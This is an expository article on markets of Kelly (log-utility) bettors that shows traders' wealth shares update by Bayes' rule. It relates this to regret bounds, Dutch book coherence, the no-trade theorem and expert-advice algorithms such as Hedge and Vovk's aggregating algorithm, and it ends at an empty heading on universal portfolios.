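# Markets of log-utility traders as Bayesian learners

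## Log-wealth betting, Bayes' rule and regret

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain event, such as an election result, so the price of a contract works as a forecast. Traders who judge events well take money from traders who judge them badly, which gives them more influence on the next price. If every trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, each trader's share of total wealth changes exactly as the probability of a hypothesis changes under Bayes' rule. The same arithmetic appears in forecasting algorithms that involve no money, in a method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and in learning programs built from competing parts. It therefore bears on the wider question of when a collection of parts with separate beliefs behaves like one reasoner.

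The tools come from gambling theory and Bayesian statistics. A single bettor facing fixed prices is enough to introduce them.

### Prices, odds and the Kelly stake

A contract pays 1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.40, a buyer who gives the event a probability of 0.40 expects to break even, so the price can be read as a probability. Bookmakers state the same terms as odds. At odds of b to 1, a winning stake of 1 earns a profit of b. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) converts between odds and the price q with q = 1/(1 + b). A price of 0.40 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, since the buyer risks 0.40 to gain 0.60.

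Suppose a bettor with wealth W gives the event a probability p that is higher than q. If the bettor spends a fraction f of that wealth on contracts, the money buys fW/q of them. Wealth becomes W(1 − f + f/q) if the event occurs and W(1 − f) if it does not. Leaving out the constant ln W, the expected logarithm of wealth is

p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to f is zero, which gives

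p(1 − q)/(q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Multiplying out leaves p − q = f(1 − q), and so

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

This is the Kelly stake. When p is below q, the bettor instead spends a fraction (q − p)/q of wealth on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − q and pays if the event does not occur.

With p = 0.60, q = 0.40 and a wealth of 100, the bettor stakes a third of that wealth, buying 83.33 contracts for 33.33. The bettor ends with 150 if the event occurs and 66.67 if it does not. For these and any other values of p and q, wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event occurs and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

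A bettor who cared only about expected wealth would stake everything on any favourable contract. In the example, expected wealth would then grow by half with each bet and reach about 58 times its starting value after ten. But that average comes entirely from the case in which the event occurs ten times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 165, and in every other case the bettor ends with nothing. Kelly (1956) observed in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* that a gambler who bet this way forever "would be broke with probability one".

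Less extreme overbetting can also drive wealth towards zero, even though each bet is favourable. If the bettor in the example stakes two thirds of wealth each time, twice the Kelly stake, the logarithm of wealth falls by an average of 0.024 per bet. Wealth shrinks towards zero when the fraction staked is above a critical value, here about 0.63. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), credits Dubins and Savage with noticing this critical fraction.

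### Where the logarithm comes from

Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces logarithmic utility to Daniel Bernoulli, who introduced it around 1730 in connection with the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, came to it much later from communication theory. He imagined a gambler with a noisy private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equal teams while bets at even money are still open. Kelly showed that the greatest rate at which the gambler's capital can grow equals the rate, in Shannon's sense, at which the wire transmits information. If the wire is right three times in four, the gambler should stake half the capital on each game, and the capital then grows by about 14 per cent a game over the long run.

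Kelly used the logarithm because each bet multiplies a gambler's wealth by some factor when winnings are reinvested. The logarithms of these factors add up, and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. He said explicitly that this reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. It does not apply in his example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and who cannot reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise expected winnings on every bet. The case for the logarithm depends on compounding and on the freedom to choose the size of the stake.

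Kelly proved that his gambler eventually overtakes, and stays ahead of, anyone who divides the money in different fixed proportions. Breiman compared the rule with every strategy, including those that change with past results. He found that no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a large enough target fortune, and that any strategy that does not come to resemble Kelly's falls behind by an unbounded factor. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* shows that at every date, not just in the limit, the ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1. All of these results rest on the strong assumption that the bettor knows the true probabilities.

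### Betting on every outcome at once

Now let there be several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, with a contract on each. The price of outcome k is q_k, and the prices add up to 1. The bettor divides the whole of wealth among the contracts, putting a fraction s_k on outcome k. Holding cash is still possible in effect, because one contract of every kind costs 1 in total and pays 1 for certain. If outcome k occurs, wealth is multiplied by s_k/q_k, which is also the form that *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) gives to Kelly's original set-up. The expected growth in the logarithm of wealth is

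Σ p_k ln(s_k/q_k) = Σ p_k ln s_k − Σ p_k ln q_k.

The prices appear only in the second sum, which the bettor cannot control. The first sum is largest when s_k = p_k, since ln x ≤ x − 1 gives Σ p_k ln(s_k/p_k) ≤ Σ s_k − Σ p_k = 0. The bettor therefore stakes on each outcome a fraction of wealth equal to its probability, whatever the prices are. Kelly wrote that "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!", and Breiman states the result as a proposition, omitting the proof as a simple computation.

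This split gives the same position as the Kelly stake, even though the Kelly stake depends on the price and the split does not. In the earlier example, the bettor would now put 60 on the event at 0.40, which buys 150 contracts, and 40 against it at 0.60, which buys 66.67. Together, 66.67 contracts of each kind are equivalent to 66.67 in cash. The remaining 83.33 contracts on the event cost 33.33, as before.

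In *Gambling*, Verkes works through a race between three horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each horse pays three for one (a price of 1/3). The bettor puts half of their wealth on the first horse and a quarter on each of the others. Their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the first horse wins and by 0.75 if it loses, so it grows by about 6 per cent a race in the long run. The two quarter stakes would be poor bets on their own, because each horse's price is higher than its chance of winning. Combined with half of the stake on the first horse, though, they return 0.75 of the bettor's wealth whichever horse wins, the same as holding that amount in cash.

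The argument fails if the track keeps a share as a fee. The prices then add up to more than 1 and the cancelling bets lose money, so the gambler has to hold back cash instead, and the stakes depend on the odds again. Kelly solved that case too, with a more complicated formula.

With s_k = p_k, expected growth is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k),

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between belief and price. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a belief of 0.60 against a price of 0.40 it is 0.081, or roughly 8 per cent a bet. A bettor who may buy the contract but never bet against it collects this growth only when belief is above the price. When belief is below the price, as *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) notes, the best stake is zero and so is the growth, although the divergence is still positive.

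The 8 per cent is the growth the bettor expects if their belief is correct. Actual growth depends on the true distribution, p*. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models bet on football, gives it as D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p). The bettor therefore gains only if the belief p is closer to the truth than the price q is. If the true probability in the example is 0.50, belief and price are equally wrong and growth is zero. If it is 0.45, the bettor loses about 4 per cent a bet while expecting to gain 8.

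### Bayes' rule, log loss and regret

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a finite set of hypotheses and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Hypothesis i has weight h_i and gives probability p_i to the next event. The forecaster's own probability is the weighted average m = Σ h_i p_i, called the mixture forecast. Once the result is known, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that result and divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it. The new weights, called posterior weights, are h_i p_i/m if the event occurs and h_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − m) if it does not.

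Two hypotheses about a coin, A and B, start with equal weight. The chance of heads is 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, so the mixture forecast for heads is 0.6. After one head, the weights on A and B are 2/3 and 1/3, and the forecast is 0.667. After a second head, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the forecast is 0.72. A tail on the third toss moves the weights closer together, to 0.571 and 0.429.

Log loss scores a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 0.5 to the actual result loses 0.69, and one who gave it 0.01 loses 4.6. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single bad round can produce a very large loss, as *Soft-Bayes* (2019) notes. If a hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens, its loss is infinite and its weight falls permanently to zero.

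Log loss also links forecasting to the bettor described earlier. When outcome k occurs, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth changes by ln(p_k/q_k), which is the price's log loss minus the bettor's. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) makes the same connection for a bet at even odds. In the running example, when the event occurs, the log loss is 0.916 for the price and 0.511 for the bettor. The difference, 0.405, is the logarithm of 1.5, the factor by which the bettor's wealth grew.

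A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best member of some group, judged once all the results are in. A gave the sequence of three tosses a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, B gave it 0.096, and the mixture gave it 0.112. Their total losses are 2.056, 2.343 and 2.189, so the mixture's regret, measured against A, is 0.134.

The regret of a Bayesian mixture is bounded. The probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence is the sum of the probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the starting weights. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least h_i times the probability under hypothesis i, where h_i is that hypothesis's starting weight. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most ln(1/h_i). *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this derivation line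 by line. With N equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is ln N, which *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) treats as well known. Total regret is therefore at most 0.69 for the two coin hypotheses and 6.9 for a thousand hypotheses, however long the sequence is.

The argument doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The bound on regret would hold even if an opponent chose each result to make the forecaster do badly. But the guarantee is only relative to the hypotheses, so if they all forecast badly, the mixture may too.

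### Coherence

Betting also defines coherence, which, unlike regret, depends on whether forecasts fit together and not on how they turn out. A set of probabilities is coherent if no combination of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. Philosophers call a combination that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

*Dutch Book Arguments*, William Talbott's supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of someone who assigns probability 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. That person will pay 1.02 for a pair of bets that together return 1, and so loses 0.02 whatever happens. The incoherence is between probabilities held at the same time. The encyclopedia's separate entry on Dutch books states the general theorem that prices violating the axioms of probability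 always allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It also gives the converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, that prices obeying the axioms allow no such set, provided the kinds of bet are restricted.

Beliefs can pass that test on every single day and still fail across days. In Talbott's second example, a person gives T a probability of 1/5 and gives S, on the condition that T is true, a probability of 1/2. The person also plans to move to 0.6 for S on learning that T is true, where Bayes' rule would say 0.5. A bookmaker who knows the plan proceeds as follows:

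- The bookmaker sells the person, for 0.02, a bet that pays 0.10 if T is true.
- The bookmaker buys from the person, for 0.50, a bet that pays 1 if S is true, on the understanding that it is off if T turns out false.
- If T turns out true, the bookmaker sells the person the same bet on S for 0.60.

If T is false, the person loses the 0.02. If T is true, the person gains 0.08 on the first bet but loses 0.10 by selling at 0.50 and buying back at 0.60, whether or not S is true. The loss is therefore 0.02 in every case. It results from the person's plan for changing their probabilities, even though those probabilities were consistent at each moment.

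*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* stresses that the trap works only against someone who follows an updating rule fixed in advance, and credits the first published demonstration to Paul Teller in 1973, who attributed it to David Lewis. A bookmaker cannot plan bets against a person who chooses new probabilities on the spot, with no rule. Whether the possibility of a sure loss makes a person irrational is also contested. The Encyclopedia's entry observes that an incoherent person can decline to bet, or may meet someone who takes the wrong side of the bets and hands over a sure gain. Gallow goes further and holds that the arguments based on bets made at different times do not establish Bayes' rule at all. These objections are about what a person ought to believe. A market maker that has to quote a price to everyone cannot decline to bet, and a sure-loss combination is an ordinary way for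 it to lose money.

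## A repeated market of full Kelly traders

In a market, the traders' own bets determine the price, which so far we have treated as fixed by someone else. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which an auctioneer matches buyers with sellers and makes no profit or loss. Everyone in their market is a full Kelly trader, who stakes exactly the Kelly amount at the current price. The traders bet on an event, settle up once they know the result, and use their remaining wealth to bet on the next event.

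### The clearing price

Let w_i be trader i's share of total wealth, so that the shares add up to 1, and let p_i be the probability that trader i gives to the event. At a price of q, a trader with p_i above q spends a fraction (p_i − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth on contracts that cost q each. If total wealth is 1, the number of contracts this buys is

x_i = w_i(p_i − q)/(q(1 − q)).

A trader with p_i below q spends a fraction (q − p_i)/q of their wealth on opposite contracts at 1 − q each, which buys w_i(q − p_i)/(q(1 − q)) of them. Buying an opposite contract is the same as selling an ordinary one, because the ordinary contract's buyer puts up q, its seller puts up 1 − q, and the winner collects the 1. The formula for x_i therefore also covers sellers, with negative values representing sales.

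At the price the auctioneer is looking for, purchases equal sales and the x_i add up to zero. The factor q(1 − q) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σ w_i(p_i − q) = 0. Since the shares add up to 1,

q = Σ w_i p_i.

The market price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

### Wealth shares after the result

A Kelly bet multiplies trader i's wealth by p_i/q if the event occurs and by (1 − p_i)/(1 − q) if it does not, so the trader's share becomes w_i p_i/q or w_i(1 − p_i)/(1 − q), respectively. The new shares already add up to 1 because Σ w_i p_i = q.

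This is Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of the weights h_i and the price in place of the mixture forecast m. If the starting shares equal the Bayesian's starting weights, the shares equal the posterior weights after every result, and each new price equals the Bayesian's forecast of the next event. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) find the same rule in a model whose traders also spend part of their wealth, and conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

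This holds even if no trader uses Bayes' rule. The price can improve just because money passes between traders who never change their minds. Traders may also change their forecasts from one event to the next, as long as hypothesis i makes the same forecasts as trader i.

Three traders, A, B and C, start with equal wealth and give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 each time it might happen. The first price is 0.50, so A stakes 60 per cent of their wealth on the event, C stakes 60 per cent of theirs against it, and B does not trade. If the event occurs, A wins C's stake, which is a fifth of all the wealth in the market, and the next price is 0.62. B's probability is still 0.5, which is now below the price, so B stakes 19 per cent of their wealth against the event and loses it if the event occurs again.

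| | A (0.8) | B (0.5) | C (0.2) | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| The event occurs | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| It occurs again | 0.688 | 0.269 | 0.043 | 0.694 |
| It does not occur | 0.449 | 0.439 | 0.112 | 0.601 |

A Bayesian might start with three equally likely hypotheses about a coin, under which the chance of heads is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Two heads in a row have probabilities of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04 under the three hypotheses. Dividing each by their sum, 0.93, gives posterior weights of 0.688, 0.269 and 0.043, which are the traders' shares after two occurrences. The forecast for a third head is 0.688 × 0.8 + 0.269 × 0.5 + 0.043 × 0.2 = 0.694, the same as the price. The order of the results does not affect the final row of the table, because each result only multiplies a trader's wealth by a factor and the common total cancels.

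### Several outcomes, and news that settles only part of the question

The same equality holds when there are many possible outcomes and a contract on each. A Kelly trader spends a fraction p_ik of their wealth on outcome k, where p_ik is the probability they give it, and so holds w_i p_ik/q_k contracts on it. Since one contract of every kind costs 1 in total, a total wealth of 1 buys exactly one contract on each outcome. Setting Σ w_i p_ik/q_k equal to 1 gives

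q_k = Σ w_i p_ik.

If outcome k occurs, each contract on it pays 1 and trader i's share becomes w_i p_ik/q_k, which is again Bayes' rule. *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (2012) describes a trader's final wealth in such a market as the trader's posterior probability given the data, and the market's prices as Bayesian model averaging, the statistical term for forecasting with a mixture.

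Sometimes traders learn only that the outcome belongs to some group E. Before this news, trader i gave E a probability of P_i(E), and the prices of the outcomes in E added up to Q(E). A contract on an outcome k in E is now worth q_k/Q(E), its old price rescaled so that the surviving prices add up to 1. Trader i holds w_i p_ik/q_k of these contracts, so the trader's contracts on all the outcomes in E are worth w_i P_i(E)/Q(E). This is the posterior weight of a hypothesis that had prior weight w_i and gave E a probability of P_i(E).

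Suppose two traders, D and E, have equal wealth and are betting on an election with three candidates. D gives the candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and E gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the prices are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Then the third candidate drops out, and the other two contracts are worth 0.5 each. D holds 0.833 of the first and 0.5 of the second, so it owns 0.667 of the wealth. Bayes' rule gives D the same posterior weight, 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.667.

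Neither trader wants to trade after the news. If they update their probabilities and reopen the market, it clears at 0.5 for each remaining candidate, and each trader would choose the contracts they already hold. A full set of contracts bought at the start therefore handles any partial news correctly.

### How far the price can fall behind a trader

Let L be the total log loss of the prices over a series of events, and L_i the total log loss of trader i's own probabilities. In every round, the logarithm of trader i's wealth changes by the price's loss minus the trader's loss. Over the whole series, trader i's share therefore grows from w_i to

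w_i e^(L − L_i).

The auctioneer puts no money in, and no Kelly trader ends with less than nothing, so nobody can own more than all the wealth there is. The expression above is therefore at most 1, and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

This is the same guarantee as for Bayesian mixtures, and it also holds for every sequence of results, but here it follows from conservation of wealth. If a trader starts with a hundredth of the wealth, the price's total loss can exceed the trader's by at most 4.6.

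The proof also shows that the gap L − L_i is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the trader's final share to their starting share. After the three events in the table, A's share has grown from 0.333 to 0.449. The prices have a total loss of 2.354 and A has a total loss of 2.056. The difference is 0.298, which equals the logarithm of 0.449/0.333 and is well below the upper bound of 1.099.

The gap cannot be negative for every trader, because the shares add up to 1 both at the start and at the end. At least one trader must end with at least the share they started with, and that trader's loss is no greater than the market's. The market's loss may therefore be lower than most traders' losses, but it is never lower than that of the trader who turns out to be the best.

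An average with fixed weights can do so. Suppose only A and B are trading, with equal wealth, and the event's true probability is 0.65, which is also the opening price. If the price stayed there, its average loss would be 0.647 per event, against 0.693 for B and 0.708 for A. But wealth moves towards the trader with the lower loss, here B. Blume and Easley show that, in the long run, the price converges to the belief of the trader with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, so it settles at 0.5, a worse forecast than the opening price. The drift towards B is very slow, at about 1.5 per cent an event, and for about the first two thousand events chance swings between A and B are at least as large as the accumulated drift.

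The advantage of a plain average can be large in practice. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the unweighted average of the entries beat 99.7 per cent of the entrants. Unlike a plain average, the wealth-weighted price has a guarantee relative to the best single trader, but it can lose the benefit of averaging as wealth becomes concentrated.

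### A simulation with a hundred traders

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 full Kelly traders with equal starting wealth. They drew each trader's belief at random between 0 and 1 and kept it fixed while the traders bet on 150 events, each with a true probability of 0.5. The price stayed very close to the fraction of events so far that had occurred.

They also plotted wealth against belief after 15 events, 10 of which had occurred. The points lay on a Beta(11, 6) curve, which is the posterior distribution of a Bayesian who starts out thinking every value of the unknown probability is equally likely and then sees 10 successes in 15 trials. The curve peaks at 10/15 and has a mean of 11/17, or 0.647. The price is close to the mean.

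The paper calls the fit "essentially perfect", which follows from the algebra. After 10 successes and 5 failures, the wealth of a trader with belief p has been multiplied by p¹⁰(1 − p)⁵ and a constant that is the same for every trader. The Beta(11, 6) curve has the same formula, up to a constant. The hundred random beliefs leave small gaps that a continuous range would fill. The simulation illustrates the theorem well but is not evidence of how people bet.

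The same paper reports that wealth still moves by Bayes' rule among the Kelly traders when other kinds of trader are present. This follows from the formula for a single bettor. If the event occurs, the ratio of Kelly trader i's wealth to Kelly trader j's is multiplied by p_i/p_j, whatever the price. The other traders affect the Kelly traders' combined share of total wealth and the price, which need no longer be an average of the Kelly traders' beliefs.

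### Where the pricing result comes from

Economists knew the pricing formula long before anyone applied it to prediction markets. In *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Norman (2026) credits Mark Rubinstein with showing that traders with logarithmic utility have a "consensus belief", a weighted average of their beliefs that a single representative trader could hold. Norman cites Rubinstein's *An aggregation theorem for securities markets* (1974) and *The Strong Case for the Generalized Logarithmic Utility Model* (1976). Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their derivation as a simpler version of Rubinstein's and cite a third paper of his, *Securities Market Efficiency in an Arrow-Debreu Economy* (1975).

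Computer scientists came to the subject from a different problem, how to combine several experts' opinions into one probability. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, proposed letting the experts trade and using the market price as the combined probability. They mention a 1959 forerunner by Eisenberg and Gale, in which bettors with fixed budgets maximise their expected payoff in a racetrack-style betting pool. With two bettors and equal budgets, the one whose probabilities are closer to even alone determines the price. If the two believe 0.8 and 0.6, the pool's price is 0.6. With two Kelly traders who have the same beliefs and equal wealth, the price would be 0.7.

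Pennock and Wellman's formulas are for traders with constant absolute risk aversion, who stake the same sum whether they are rich or poor. The price is then a geometric average of beliefs, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Traders who are less averse to risk get more weight, and wealth has no effect. If A, B and C were traders of this kind, equally averse to risk, the price would start at 0.50 and still be 0.50 after a hundred occurrences in a row. Logarithmic utility makes stakes proportional to wealth, which is how past results affect the price. Pennock's 1999 dissertation, *Aggregating Probabilistic Beliefs*, developed the market approach further, and Beygelzimer and colleagues cite it among the earlier discussions of the logarithmic case.

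### What the other assumptions do

The equality with Bayes' rule requires five conditions besides logarithmic utility. The traders must take the price as given, not revise their beliefs in response to it, be able to buy a contract on every outcome, save the same proportion of their wealth, and have no outside income.

Traders who take the price as given ignore the effect of their own bets on it. In the three-trader example, A holds a third of the wealth and pushes the price up by buying. If A allows for this and B and C do not, A buys 0.32 contracts instead of 0.40, and the price is 0.47 instead of 0.50. If the event occurs, A's share of the wealth then rises to 0.503, instead of the 0.533 given by Bayes' rule. The error from taking the price as given is negligible when every trader is small. But the process that improves the price also concentrates wealth, so a market that starts with many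 small traders may later have large ones.

Without a contract on every outcome, traders cannot act on all of their beliefs. Suppose D and E can bet only on whether the first candidate wins. If that candidate loses, their shares become 0.357 and 0.643, whether the second or the third candidate wins. A full set of contracts would have given them 0.25 and 0.75 if the third won, and would have left their shares equal if the second won, since both had given the second candidate the same probability. The shares still update by Bayes' rule, but only on the evidence that the first candidate lost.

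Traders' wealth depends on how much they save as well as on their forecasts. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of β, a measure of patience, spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and invests the rest. If all traders have the same β, it cancels out of their wealth shares. Otherwise, the ratio of trader i's wealth to trader j's is multiplied each period by β_i p_i/(β_j p_j), so patience raises a trader's share just as a good forecast does. In the long run, the trader with the highest value of ln β_i minus the KL divergence of their belief from the truth takes all the wealth. Suppose the true probability is 0.5. A trader who believes 0.5 and spends 10 per cent of their wealth each period scores −0.105, while one who believes 0.7 and spends 1 per cent scores −0.097. The second trader eventually takes all the wealth, and the price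 goes to 0.7.

If traders receive outside income, their wealth no longer reflects only their trading record. If C receives enough after the first loss to restore their starting wealth, the next price is 0.55, not 0.62. The bound on the market's loss also fails, since its proof requires total wealth to stay fixed. Blume and Easley allow their traders an income, but count its full present value as starting wealth. Their traders can sell any future income in advance because there is a contract for every possible state of the world. This treatment does not cover income that nobody can foresee or borrow against.

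### The no-trade objection

The remaining condition, that traders do not revise their beliefs in light of the price, is the one economists are most likely to reject. Suppose A offers to buy at 0.50 and someone offers to sell. If A thinks the seller is equally rational and may know something A doesn't, the offer to sell is evidence against the event, and A should lower their probability. The seller should raise theirs for the same reason. Milgrom and Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem formalizes this argument. If traders start from the same prior probabilities, have no reason to trade except new information, and all know these facts about one another, private information will not lead them to trade.

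Beygelzimer and colleagues accept that, in theory, a rational trader among rational opponents should not bet, because the price is already at least as informative as the trader's own belief. They answer, correctly, that people do trade in practice. This does not meet the objection, because the theorem about wealth shares also requires each trader to bet on a belief p_i that the price does not affect.

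The strength of this objection depends on why the traders disagree. If they have seen different evidence, it is strong, and the price is a poor summary of the evidence in any case. Suppose two traders both start at 0.50, and each independently sees evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to occur as if it is not. Both move to 0.80. The price averages their beliefs, so it is also 0.80, and they have nothing to trade. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would combine them and give the event a probability of 0.94.

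If the traders have the same evidence but different priors, A learns nothing new from C's offer to sell and has no reason to update. Norman describes differences in belief as by now well documented and calls differing priors the obvious way to model them, though he acknowledges that economics has mostly assumed common priors. Differing priors also match Bayesian inference. The hypotheses in a mixture do not adjust their forecasts in response to each other, so a trader who represents a hypothesis must not adjust to other traders' forecasts either. A computer program that forecasts by a fixed rule can easily behave this way, though it may be odd behavior for an investor.

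Pennock and Wellman suggest another way around the problem in a footnote. They assume that traders ignore the price, but note that their results would also hold if the beliefs were those traders have after learning from it. The p_i in q = Σ w_i p_i can be read the same way. But if the traders share a prior and learn everything they can from the price, they all end up believing q. The formula is then trivially true, since any weighted average of q with itself is q. Nobody trades and the shares never move, so the market no longer learns through changes in wealth. Some traders fall between this case and ignoring the price entirely. They give some weight to the price and the rest to their own opinion, which is the same as staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

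## Prediction with expert advice: the same update without money

Computer scientists arrived at the same update rule by studying a problem without traders or prices, called prediction with expert advice. In each of T rounds, a learner hears from n experts, who may be people, programs or fixed rules, and then makes a decision. At the end of the round, the learner and every expert each receive a loss. The learner tries to keep its total loss close to that of the best expert, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

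### Multiplying weights by losses

The simplest strategy is to copy whichever expert has done best so far. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give a case where it fails badly. Two experts lose 1/2 and 0 in the first round. In every later round, the expert in the lead loses 1 and the other loses 0, so the lead switches each time. Over 1,000 rounds, the copier loses at least 999, while each expert loses about 500.

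The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, avoids this trap by spreading its trust. It gives expert i a weight w_i, and after each round it multiplies the weight by exp(−ηℓ_i), where ℓ_i is the expert's loss in that round and η is the learning rate. It then divides every weight by the total so that they add up to 1. If the weights start equal and L_i is expert i's total loss so far, then

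w_i = exp(−ηL_i)/Σ_j exp(−ηL_j).

The learner can follow one expert, chosen at random with probabilities w_i, or divide a stake among the experts in the same proportions. Either way, its expected loss for the round is Σ w_i ℓ_i.

If the experts forecast probabilities and the loss is log loss, an expert who gave probability p to what happened has a loss of ℓ = −ln p, so exp(−ηℓ) becomes p^η. With η = 1 this is p, so the update is Bayes' rule, and the weights change exactly as wealth shares do in a market of full Kelly traders. Learning rates below 1 correspond to more cautious betting.

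The market differs from Hedge in how it uses the weights. The market price is the weighted average of the traders' forecasts, so the market's loss is the log loss of that average, while Hedge's loss is the weighted average of the traders' losses. In the earlier example with traders A, B and C, the opening price has a log loss of 0.693 if the event occurs, while the traders' log losses average 0.842. This gap explains why the market has a much stronger guarantee.

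### Which losses allow constant regret

For any loss and any learning rate, define the quantity

M = −(1/η) ln Σ w_i exp(−ηℓ_i)

for each round. The sum inside the logarithm is the total by which the algorithm divides the weights. These totals multiply together from round to round, so the values of M add up neatly. Over all T rounds, they come to at most L_i + (1/η) ln(1/w_i), where w_i is expert i's starting weight. With η = 1 this is the limit on how far the Kelly market can fall behind a trader. A learner whose loss never exceeds M in any round therefore has a regret of at most (ln n)/η against n equally weighted experts, however long the game lasts.

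Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm (1990) updates its weights as Hedge does, then looks for a forecast whose loss is at most M whatever the outcome. A loss is called η-mixable if such a forecast exists for every set of expert forecasts and every set of weights. Log loss is mixable with η = 1 because M is the log loss of the weighted average forecast when η = 1. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) reports Vovk's result that the aggregating algorithm keeps regret below (ln n)/η for any η-mixable loss, and that no algorithm can keep regret below a constant if the loss is not mixable for any η.

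Squared loss, the square of the difference between the forecast and a result of 0 or 1, is also mixable. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives Vovk's formula for the forecast and the learning rates for which it works, in this case anything up to 2. Suppose two equally weighted experts forecast 0.9 and 0.5, and η is 2. M is then 0.116 if the event occurs and 0.455 if it doesn't. The plain average, 0.70, would lose 0.49 if the event didn't occur, which is more than M. Vovk's formula gives 0.67, which loses 0.109 if the event occurs and 0.449 if it doesn't, both less than M.

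With ten experts, the regret under squared loss is therefore at most 1.15. A learner that uses plain averaging needs a learning rate of 1/2 or less, which raises the bound to 4.6. Plain averaging works under a condition called exp-concavity. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) describes mixability as a weaker version of this condition that requires just enough of the loss for constant regret.

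Now take losses that can be anything between 0 and 1. The learner has no clever forecast to choose and simply receives Σ w_i ℓ_i. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, shows that this exceeds M by at most η/8. Total regret is therefore at most

(ln n)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the second term large, and a low one makes the first term large. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n/T), where it equals √((T/2) ln n). Setting this rate requires knowing T in advance. A learner that doesn't know T can restart the algorithm at intervals with a new rate.

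For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34 in the bounded case and ln 10, or about 2.3, under log loss. The ratio of the two numbers means little because their units differ. The largest possible loss in a single round is 1 in the bounded case, while log loss has no maximum. Their growth can still be compared, and after 100,000 rounds the first bound has risen to about 339 while the second has not changed.

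No better algorithm could remove this growth. Suppose one expert always calls heads, another always calls tails, the coin is fair, and each wrong call adds a loss of 1. Every learner's expected loss over 1,000 tosses is 500. The luckier expert loses about 487 on average, so the learner's expected regret is close to 13, and it grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Under squared loss, a learner could forecast 0.5 every time and lose only 250 in total, far less than either expert. Squared loss and log loss reward forecasts between the extremes because they are curved, unlike a loss that is linear in the forecast.

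Losses that are not mixable still allow a weaker guarantee. *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) sets out the general version of Vovk's algorithm, in which the learner's loss may be as high as CM for some constant C. Summing over rounds bounds the total loss by C times the best expert's loss, plus (C/η) ln n. When C is above 1, this bound is useful mainly if some expert has a very small loss.

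The update can also be derived without gambling. Reid and colleagues describe it as a compromise between fitting the latest result and staying close to the old weights. The new weights minimise the weighted average of the experts' losses in the last round, plus 1/η times the KL divergence of the new weights from the old. With log loss and η = 1, this gives Bayes' rule. Other measures of distance can replace KL divergence, and some of the resulting algorithms also have constant regret. But *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (Mhammedi and Williamson, 2018) proves that KL divergence gives the lowest worst-case regret in this family. It also shows that any loss for which an alternative achieves constant regret is mixable in Vovk's sense. These results give a good reason to use the Bayesian update even when the learner's goal involves neither probabilities nor money.

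### Cover's universal portfolio

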